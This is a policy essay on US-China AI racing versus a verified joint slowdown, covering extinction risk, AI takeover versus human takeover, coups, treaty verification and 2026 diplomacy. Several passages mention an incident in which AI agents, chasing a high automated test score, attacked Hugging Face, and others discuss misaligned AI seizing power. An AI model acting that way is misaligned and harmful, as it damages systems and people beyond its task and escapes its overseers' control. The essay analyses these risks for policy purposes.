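The simplest argument that loss of control is worse is that it could kill everyone. A superintelligence that wanted land, energy or raw materials for some other purpose might kill people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared this to building a hydroelectric dam that floods an anthill.

If AI killed everyone, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders would die too. If China dominated the world instead, those leaders and many Chinese citizens might do well, and most other people would probably survive.

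Finally, people living under a dictatorship may regain their freedom, but extinction is permanent. The Nazis ruled Germany for only 12 years. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. North Korea's Kim family has ruled for more than 76 years, but even that is short compared with the future that extinction would cut off.

About 1.4 billion people live under the Chinese Communist Party today, and most of them would presumably say their lives are worth living. So anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be worse than extinction must expect something much worse than present-day China.

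### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes a regime that demands complete subservience and lasts for many millennia, or forever. It would trap millions or billions of people with little hope of change, which the article considers as bad as extinction or even worse. Even short-lived totalitarian regimes have done enormous harm. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

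Totalitarian regimes usually fall because of internal resistance, war or a failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). Advanced AI could help a dictator guard against all three.

Resistance succeeds partly because dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and informers may stop informing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that powerful AI may end this dependence. Police could also use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters, and perhaps to detect lies.

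A regime with a large enough military lead would no longer have to fear war. It could monitor other countries' technology and attack any country that started to catch up.

Succession is harder to solve because every dictator dies. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* calls death a natural brake on any set of values or power structure. But a dictator could leave the army and the police to an AI with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals, and engineers could use error correction to stop those goals from drifting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to guarantee from AI supporters than from human ones.

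In a draft chapter quoted by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan thought that a totalitarian regime's survival depended mainly on succession, and that contact with freer countries could demoralise its future leaders. If so, a dictatorship that ruled the whole world would be much more stable than one that ruled half of it, since it would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries to compare itself with. The argument that authoritarian rule would be permanent therefore relies on the same premise as the argument for racing, that the first country to build advanced AI gains complete dominance. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, some countries would stay independent, and Chinese rule elsewhere would be less likely to last.

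Whether authoritarian rule would be permanent also depends on alignment. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they can't threaten an AI agent into confessing or complying, and because automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The unemployed might not matter to a regime with loyal robots, but the point about compliance is stronger. An AI that enforced a dead dictator's wishes for a thousand years would have to be more reliably aligned than any AI that exists today.

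In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a dilemma. Misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, while aligned AGI would give its owners enough power to rule everyone else. The dilemma can be avoided, and they look for alignment methods that would not make misuse easier. But the dilemma implies that people who think alignment is easy, as Bessent seems to, have the most reason to fear a permanent dictatorship. Those who think alignment is nearly hopeless should expect a Chinese attempt at permanent rule to end in loss of control.

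Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism are low but very rough. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. Econlib (2008) reports Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. Neither estimate is conditional on China building superintelligence first, which is the case that matters for racing. 80,000 Hours comes closer when it gives a dictator who tries to entrench himself a 5% chance of success, assuming the technology makes it possible. It chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore much of that resistance, so a hawk can reasonably use a higher number.

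Caplan's argument also applies to the safety side's proposals. He warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. An international body strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence might be a target for people who want to seize its power. 80,000 Hours takes this danger seriously but adds that some risks may be impossible to manage without strong institutions, and it doesn't claim to know how to balance the two.

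### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares an AI seizing the world with a person or small group using AI to do the same. In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can monitor it far more closely than any society monitors its members. He found the models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

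But an AI or person that took over the world wouldn't be average, so he then asks what a takeover would reveal about whoever carried it out. An AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed badly. The AI's goals would also be harder to guess than a human's, since AI values could vary more widely, and the AIs that seized power might have some of the worst values in that range.

Davidson thinks this is a weaker reason for pessimism than it seems, because whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it respects the law and accepts correction, and only partly on its long-term goals. So developers might fail to make it obedient but still give it fairly good values.

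Davidson expects people who seize absolute power to be unusually likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and ruthless manipulation. They might be sadistic or want revenge, whereas an AI with alien values would have little reason to torture anyone. But a dictator might become kinder after winning, since he would no longer need to hurt people to keep power. Davidson also worries that a human ruler would make more disastrous mistakes than a superintelligence, unless he followed its advice.

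The weakest part of his comparison is its reliance on how AI behaved in early 2025. He himself expected later models to be trained much more on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job rather than being kind. He thought an AI trained mostly this way might fill the future with things of almost no value to humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high automated score, so his worry now seems to deserve more weight than his optimism.

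Others have concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average than an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that the question came up often at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering, and that the commenter and several others had reached this view.

Much of Davidson's argument concerns how well the winner would use the distant future. A reader who cares mainly about people alive today could accept it and still prefer a human dictator to an AI takeover, because an AI, unlike a dictator, may not need subjects. Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't clearly favour racing, because it applies to anyone who uses AI to seize the world, including an American.

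### The danger of an American dictatorship

Racing makes it more likely that the United States controls the most powerful AI. The value of that depends on how much better American control would be than Chinese control. Comparing Chinese control with an ideal democracy makes racing look better than it is.

*AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes the danger as comparable to that of an AI takeover and much more neglected. It suggests that the best way for someone to take over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI, probably the United States. If the United States won the race, its government would therefore become a more tempting target for a coup.

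A coup on that scale would be a sharp break from the present. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns even 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. She argues that advanced AI could concentrate power much further.

Democracies already use some of the same tools as dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of government and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism "do not map neatly to regime type". These features include the central collection of huge amounts of personal data, weak oversight, and the mixing of civilian and military systems, none of which requires especially advanced AI. The comparison shows that democratic governments can build tools for repression, but not that they are as likely as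 dictatorships to use them.

Amodei worries about this too. In January 2026 he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more pessimistic and think it plausible that "no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

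Suppose an American dictatorship would be as bad as Chinese dominance, which the illustrative calculation values at 0.3. An 18% chance of one is then enough to put pacing ahead, because it lowers the value of a US-led outcome to about 0.87. This assumes that racing and pacing make a coup equally likely. If a hurried, secret project makes one easier, as Katzke and Futerman think, the case for racing is even weaker. But for someone who values authoritarian dominance at −1, racing stays ahead no matter how likely an American dictatorship is, because pacing triples the chance of Chinese dominance.

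### How much worse would Chinese control be?

The strongest reason to expect Chinese control to be worse than American control is that a Chinese dictator wouldn't need a coup, because the Party already commands the army, the courts and the press. An American president who wanted the same power would have to overcome elections, judges, state governments and journalists, and would normally have to leave office after eight years. Anthropic adds that the Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress minorities, and that it exports technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. Anthropic also argues that the political system of the place where the most capable AI is first built will shape the rules for how the technology develops.

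But American checks on power also depend on people. A court order works because officials obey it, and a general can't stage a coup if his soldiers refuse to take part. If AI replaces enough officials and soldiers, those checks weaken for the same reason that a Chinese dictator would gain power. The American system is still safer, provided that Americans protect its checks before they hand much of the government's work to AI. Doing that would take time, and a race would leave less of it.

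*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that an authoritarian government is not necessarily an aggressive one. A government can oppress its own citizens without threatening people in other countries, and Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of the Party's AI-enabled repression. On this view, Americans should look at how a country behaves abroad.

A hawk can fairly reply that the Chinese people matter too, and that a government with overwhelming power might stop respecting borders. But concern for the Chinese people supports racing less than it seems to. If the United States builds superintelligence first, the Party will probably still rule China, and it will soon have powerful AI of its own, so much of the repression that hawks fear inside China would happen no matter which country built superintelligence first. Racing would prevent that repression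 only if the United States used its advantage to force the Party to change or to remove it from power, which few American politicians propose and which might start a war.

Some safety advocates also argue that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with control would make it quicker than Washington to shut down a dangerous AI. Even if that is true, it affects how likely a Chinese AI is to escape control and has little to do with how people would live under one that obeyed the Party.

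Chinese control seems likely to be worse than American control, mainly because the Party already faces so few checks. How much worse is far less clear. People will see a huge difference or a small one depending on whether they expect American institutions to survive superintelligence.

### How much extinction risk would you accept?

A thought experiment can put a number on these judgements. In it, a policy cuts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by ten percentage points but adds some risk of human extinction. The only other possible outcome is a free world in which people control AI. The number is the largest added risk of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for that cut.

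Let a free world be worth 1, extinction 0, and permanent authoritarian rule *a*. Moving ten percentage points from authoritarian rule to a free world gains 0.1 × (1 − *a*). Each percentage point that then goes to extinction instead of a free world loses 0.01. If the most you would accept is *x* percentage points, the gain and the loss are equal there, so

*a* = 1 − *x*/10

| Most extra extinction risk accepted | Value of *a* |
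| --- | --- |
| 2 points | 0.8 |
| 5 points | 0.5 |
| 7 points | 0.3 |
| 10 points | 0 |
| 20 points | −1 |

If we assume that every Chinese victory leads to permanent rule and every loss of control leads to extinction, racing is the better choice in the illustrative calculation for anyone whose answer is above about 6.6 points.

Anyone who answers more than ten points thinks permanent authoritarian rule is worse than extinction, the view behind the Cold War slogan "better dead than red." If China were certain to build superintelligence first and use it to rule forever, such a person should hope that the superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone. Some hawks may accept that, but those who don't should give a lower answer.

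The thought experiment uses only the worst case of each outcome, but *a* in the racing formula has to cover everything that might follow if China came first and kept control of its AI. Suppose someone would accept 15 points of extra extinction risk, which values permanent rule at −0.5. They think a Chinese victory has a 10% chance of leading to permanent rule and would otherwise lead to a world worth 0.7, for an average of 0.58. They also think half of all losses of control would end in extinction, worth 0, and the rest would leave people alive in a world worth 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The formula counts loss of control as 0, so the values have to be rescaled so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. That makes *a* equal to (0.58 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 0.48.

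At that value, pacing is better than racing in the example, even though this person considers permanent dictatorship worse than extinction. Racing would be better only if they thought a Chinese victory had more than about a 19% chance of leading to permanent dictatorship.

Evidence can change some of these numbers. Research on how dictatorships end might change the 10%, and a failed coup in Washington might change what someone expects from American control. But evidence can't show whether 15 points was the right answer. Two people who agree on every fact about China and AI might still give different answers, such as five and 20.

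Part of the disagreement is over whether future generations count. Counting the people who would be born under a permanent dictatorship makes extinction look worse if their lives would still be worth living, and makes dictatorship look worse if they wouldn't be. People also disagree about whether anyone may risk extinction on behalf of others. Many people have risked their own lives for freedom, but a government that races would be risking the lives of everyone on Earth, including billions who never agreed to it and might have accepted much less risk.

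## Whether a joint slowdown could be agreed and verified

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to put everyone at risk to avoid coming second. In the illustrative calculation, an agreement that held was better than racing, even for someone who considered authoritarian dominance far worse than losing control of AI. Many safety advocates therefore ask for a mutual slowdown. Many hawks, regardless of how risky they think AI is, reject one because they expect China to cheat.

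Evidence about cheating could change either side's position. The hawk with *a* at −1 needed about a 61% chance that an agreement would hold, so good enough inspections could persuade them. A safety advocate convinced that nobody could detect cheating would have to choose between slowing down alone and not slowing down at all.

An agreement also needs two governments that want it and a way to respond to violations. But hawks mostly doubt that the United States would detect one in time.

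### How much cheating an agreement can survive

No inspection system detects every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, wanted verification good enough to detect militarily significant ones in time for the United States to respond. For AI, the time available to respond depends mostly on the size of the American lead.

Suppose the lead is seven months and that American and Chinese labs normally advance at the same speed. The two countries agree to stop or slow down, but China secretly keeps one project going. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack roughly estimates, the hidden project would take this long to catch up:

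| | It has all of a leading Chinese lab's compute | It has a quarter of that compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries agreed to stop | 7 months | 14 months |
| Both agreed to go at half speed | 14 months | Never |

With a quarter of the compute, the hidden project runs at half its normal speed, no faster than American labs openly running at half speed. A slowdown can therefore work despite much more cheating than a halt can, so a hawk who expects China to cheat has less reason to object to a slowdown.

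These time estimates are very rough. A hidden project would move more slowly if it had fewer new American models to learn from, but automated research could make it much faster.

### What an inspector could see

A secret project on the scale of today's frontier would be hard to hide. If one Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a frontier training run of about 10²⁷ calculations would take about 80,000 chips a year. With cooling, they would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as 90,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce both the number of chips and the power needed, but the site would still need a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The smuggling network that 80,000 Hours describes dealt in at least $160 million of chips, or only about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

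Better algorithms would make hiding easier. Epoch AI estimated that, up to 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by roughly two-thirds each year. If that continued, the same model would need about 9,000 chips and 12 megawatts two years into an agreement, and about 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts after four years. The smaller setup would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A slowdown might delay better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test them. Even so, an agreement for a year or two would be much easier to check than one for the decade or more that Kokotajlo and Tegmark want.

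| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chips | Count them as they leave the factory | Chips that someone diverts later |
| Existing chips | Compare declarations with sales records and visits | Smuggled or resold chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and power use | What the chips are doing |
| Declared training runs | Examine logs and repeat samples of the work | Runs that nobody declared |
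| Better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Almost anything a small team keeps to itself |

New chips are the easiest to count because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to count because, after years of smuggling, perhaps no one has a complete list of China's chips. China's first declaration would probably contain honest mistakes, and American inspectors might be unable to tell these from lies. The inspectors would also need access to the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

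### Methods that exist and methods that don't

Satellite images, power records and human inspectors are available now, but most ways of proving what a chip has been doing are still proposals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could check compliance with three example policies and find that many of the ideal solutions aren't yet technologically feasible. They remain hopeful because closer access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for the missing technology. They wrote the report at MIRI, which wants a treaty, but their point about access seems right. It also means an agreement signed soon would have to be more intrusive than one signed after the technology improved.

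*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification that could compensate for one another's weaknesses. They include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and ways of getting information from staff, such as whistleblower programmes.

One way to verify a slowdown is "compute accounting". A data centre's operator declares every job its chips ran, and inspectors check that the jobs add up to all the work the chips did. A secret training run would leave some of that work unaccounted for. The operator might try to hide this by claiming to have run some jobs twice, so inspectors need a way to handle duplicated work.

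Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. However, an AI model doesn't always give the same output for the same input, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. So inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something within that allowance.

China may not trust verification methods that rely on the chips themselves. Most of the best chips are American designs, and Beijing would worry that a chip that reports on its own use also lets Washington spy. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to look for such backdoors at scale and to protect whistleblowers from governments that want to silence them. Protecting whistleblowers may be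 harder in China, where the Party controls the courts and the police.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic, arguing that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that inspectors can observe, but civilian and military AI are often the same thing. Checking how a country uses AI would therefore expose its military and economic secrets.

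Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. They expect companies to join because members could win government contracts, while outsiders might lose access to lucrative markets.

Their objection is strongest against rules about military use. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors wouldn't need to tell them apart. But inspectors would still learn a good deal about a company's business, and a government might refuse for that reason alone. The cartel would be little help against loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a commercial company's tests, and a watermark for military systems wouldn't have covered them.

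### A draft treaty

MIRI's team published a model agreement in 2025 that shows how much a strict treaty would require. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of what frontier models now use, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and let inspectors monitor it. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to verify.

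A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be easy to break. On the assumptions above, 80 H100s could complete a run of that size in a year, using about as much power as 90 homes. But a cheat who went slightly over the limit would get a model much weaker than those already in use. Overtaking today's best models would still take thousands of chips or much better algorithms. Because better algorithms could make up for fewer chips, the draft would restrict research as well as hardware. The restriction on research is its weakest part, since an important new method might be a few pages of code, which inspectors would find harder to detect than chips. MIRI's team proposes to enforce this part through legal bans and several kinds of monitoring.

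The team believes its proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but accepts that the political will doesn't exist. An agreement that only capped new training runs at today's frontier would need far less inspection, since nobody could exceed the cap without tens of thousands of chips. It would also reduce the risk less, because labs could keep improving their models below the cap.

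### One treaty that held and one that didn't

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, in 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, with 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Both countries met the limits by 2001, and the treaty expired in 2009. They argued over details of compliance, but neither broke the main limits.

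The treaty let each country check the other's compliance instead of relying on trust. The two countries exchanged lists of their weapons, and inspectors visited bases at short notice to verify the lists. American inspectors also monitored what left a missile factory at Votkinsk. Each country could ask the other to move bombers and mobile launchers into the open so that it could count them by satellite.

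Inspectors could watch chip factories in a similar way. But a missile has one purpose, while a data centre can serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. Small errors were also tolerable under START, because the United States could still have retaliated against an attack if Russia had hidden 50 missiles. A single hidden AI project might matter much more if being first brings lasting dominance. People who agree with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence can therefore accept weaker inspections than people who don't.

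Hawks can point to a much worse precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

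The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can sign an agreement, break it on an enormous scale and keep most of the details secret for more than 15 years. It is also a warning against relying on whistleblowers, because very few of the many people who knew something about the programme told foreigners. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed that the United States had a secret programme too. The same kind of suspicion could just as easily lead an AI lab to cheat.

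The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, however, so its record is weak evidence of how well inspections work. A biological weapons laboratory is also easier to hide than a frontier training run, because it can pass for a vaccine plant while the training run needs a very large data centre. That difference narrows as algorithms improve and the necessary data centre shrinks. AI is more tempting to develop, too, because both Washington and Beijing see military value in it, whereas the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them.

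### What either side could do about a violation

START had no court or police force to punish violations, but either country could withdraw and resume building weapons, and both had kept the factories and engineers to do so. The same threat could support an AI agreement. If the United States caught China cheating, it could return to full speed with its larger supply of chips, but it would have to act before it lost its lead.

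Washington could threaten to cut off chips and rented computing power, but it already restricts both, so it has less left to cut off. It could also offer to relax those restrictions as long as China complied. Sabotage would be a more dangerous option.

Beijing would also have to worry about American compliance. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear commitments. A Chinese government might reasonably wonder whether the next president would honour an AI agreement. Senate approval would make the agreement harder to abandon, but requires a two-thirds majority.

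### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the two governments haven't agreed to anything that would need inspectors. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits.

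They described it slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the next exchange would occur by November, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said in November. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

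Important details of the US-China AI incident channel are missing. The White House gave no start date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the countries would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need a common threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.

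China continued to publicly support talks through October. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reported in September that the Foreign Ministry still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. A UN process would give China more allies, but it might take much longer than an agreement between two countries.

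On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be more useful for safety than the incident channel, since it could prevent some accidents instead of just reporting them, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone built new models.

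Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

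The idea also had a precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes it much harder to check.

Trump went further than Bessent on 20 November. He told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had long argued that regulation would help China win, so this was a change in what he was willing to say. He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and the presidents were to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

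Both governments are therefore willing to talk about some dangers of AI, but neither has offered to slow down. In the interview where Bessent described the military agreement, he also said American labs needed to keep their technological lead. Hawks may be right that China wouldn't sign a slowdown, but the United States isn't currently offering one.

### Does a lead help at the bargaining table?

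Anthropic argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. Critics think that pursuing a lead persuades Beijing that talks are meant to hold China back while American companies continue.

Events in November fit neither claim very well. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman was asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026, in Chinese). Yet Xi met Trump three days later and called for closer communication on AI safety.

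So American pressure didn't end the talks. But Xi had other reasons to attend. He was hosting a regional summit in Shenzhen, and the two countries were negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way. The talks also required very little of China, and Beijing might behave differently if Washington asked it to open its data centres to inspectors.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows. In VOA's account of the incident channel, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. That suggests a larger American lead might help, but it might also make China refuse any agreement that would keep it behind permanently, and the United States might see little reason to offer China anything.

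The Cold War offers some support for both claims. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. The two countries didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

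Pressure worked better in the 1980s, though not at first. When the United States began placing new medium-range missiles in Western Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of that type. A new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was a major reason for the agreement. But unlike in 1946, the United States was also willing to give up the weapons that had given it the advantage.

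A lead therefore seems most useful in bargaining when the country that holds it is prepared to trade some of it away. Amodei's combination of safety talks and chip controls may look to Beijing more like the offer of 1946. Washington could make a better offer by relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections, but it would then have less time to detect cheating. On IFP's figures, under an agreement to stop, halving the American advantage in compute would let a hidden project with a full lab's compute catch up about three months sooner.

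The United States could make some concessions without giving up any chips. For example, it could require its own labs to accept the same inspections it wanted in China. That would partly meet the demand, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that American companies face the same rules.

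## What evidence could move each side

Successful inspections of American labs might persuade some hawks that inspections in China could work too. Most news about AI doesn't change minds. In 2026, people on both sides often took the same event as proof that they had been right.

### What makes an observation useful

Evidence can narrow the disagreement if the two sides expect different results and the result bears on a premise that at least one side's conclusion depends on. For example, if a couple disagree about the condition of a used car's gearbox, and one of them would decide whether to buy the car based on it, a mechanic's report is useful.

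A result is evidence for a claim only if the opposite result would make the claim less likely. A hawk who calls a strong Chinese model a reason to speed up should therefore accept a weak one as a reason to ease off. If he would also call the weak model a reason to speed up, to widen the lead, his view doesn't depend on the quality of Chinese models. Similarly, a safety advocate who worries more after an accident should worry at least slightly less after a year without one.

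Vague observations are easy to explain away. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it would mean for China to "lead in AI". One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. He also asks whether an advantage helps attackers or defenders, whether a country can deploy it at scale, and whether the next model release would erase it. People who agreed on such details beforehand would find it harder to dispute afterwards whether China had taken the lead.

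Writing forecasts down also helps. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts later remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

### Facts that both sides claim

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model as good as the best American one. A hawk concludes that the United States must develop AI faster, while a safety advocate concludes that racing achieves little because nobody can hold a lead for long. The formula for comparing racing with pacing shows that both can be reasoning correctly.

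In the illustrative example, the United States had a 90% chance of being first if it raced and 70% if it paced. Suppose that, after seeing the new Chinese model, both people think pacing now gives only a 50% chance. The hawk thinks racing would still give 80%, so racing is better, 0.688 to 0.595. The safety advocate thinks Chinese labs would keep up whatever the Americans did, so racing would give only 60% and pacing is better, 0.595 to 0.576. Although they agree about how good the Chinese model is, they disagree about how much the gap depends on American speed. A change in American speed or in Chinese access to American models might settle that, but another strong Chinese model wouldn't.

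After DeepSeek's releases in January 2025, some people concluded that export controls on chips had failed, while Amodei concluded that they mattered more than ever. In his ChinaTalk interview, he said that the cost of a given level of capability was already falling roughly fourfold a year and that DeepSeek had stayed on this trend. For him, the news was that a Chinese company had done it. He thought China's ability to stay near the frontier would depend on whether its companies could get far more chips, perhaps millions instead of tens of thousands.

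Alignment failures divide people in a similar way. After the attack on Hugging Face, a safety advocate might raise their estimate of the risk of losing control from 20% to 30% under racing and from 5% to 10% under pacing. Pacing would then score well above racing, 0.702 to 0.654. A hawk might instead decide that if American labs have such accidents, Chinese labs will have worse ones. If he raises only his estimate of the Chinese risk, from 20% to 40%, racing's small advantage in the original example grows from less than 0.01 to about 0.02.

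Amodei makes both arguments in one essay. He treats the attack as a reason to slow down, but he also writes, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That claim is odd, because US companies' failure to prevent those risks helped prompt the essay. Evidence about accidents in Chinese projects would help, as would evidence that careful developers have fewer accidents than hurried ones.

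Both sides could also read a large American lead as support for their own view. Safety advocates see it as giving the US time for safety work, while hawks see it as a sign that current policy is working. Bauschard adds that Beijing might think it is running out of time and act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can.

The two sides even draw opposite policies from the fact that Chinese labs learn from American models. Representative Casar wants a pause partly because he thinks an American pause would slow China as well. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* quotes him as saying that "Chinese models currently get trained on American models". Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican who spoke at the same event, scoffed at the idea of limiting America and expecting China to go along. Hawks treat the copying as theft and want to stop it. But the more they succeed, the weaker Casar's argument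 becomes, because a Chinese lab that has learned to manage without American models won't slow down when those models stop improving.

### Observations that could settle something

The table below lists some more useful observations. The thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any source.

| Crux | Should move a hawk towards slowing down | Should move a safety advocate towards racing | Could people see it in time? |
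| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the lead depend on American speed? | A year after American labs cut off most distillation, the gap on private tests is ten months or more | The gap is still seven months or less | Probably, by late 2027 |
| Will China get enough chips? | Through 2028, China has less than a tenth of American compute, including smuggled and rented chips | China has more than a quarter | Mostly, since chip factories take years to build |
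| Is the Chinese state racing? | Chinese labs stay separate even after AI visibly speeds up AI research | The state puts half of China's AI compute into one AGI project | The buildings, yes; their purpose, perhaps not |
| Does extra time make AI safer? | Serious failures are common, and three more months of work halve them in outsiders' secret tests | Methods chosen in advance keep working on two stronger generations, with no extra time | Only for models short of superintelligence |
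| Does being first bring lasting dominance? | Rivals match every major advance within a year, and missile submarines stay hidden | AI lets one navy reliably track another's submarines | Governments would keep much of it secret |
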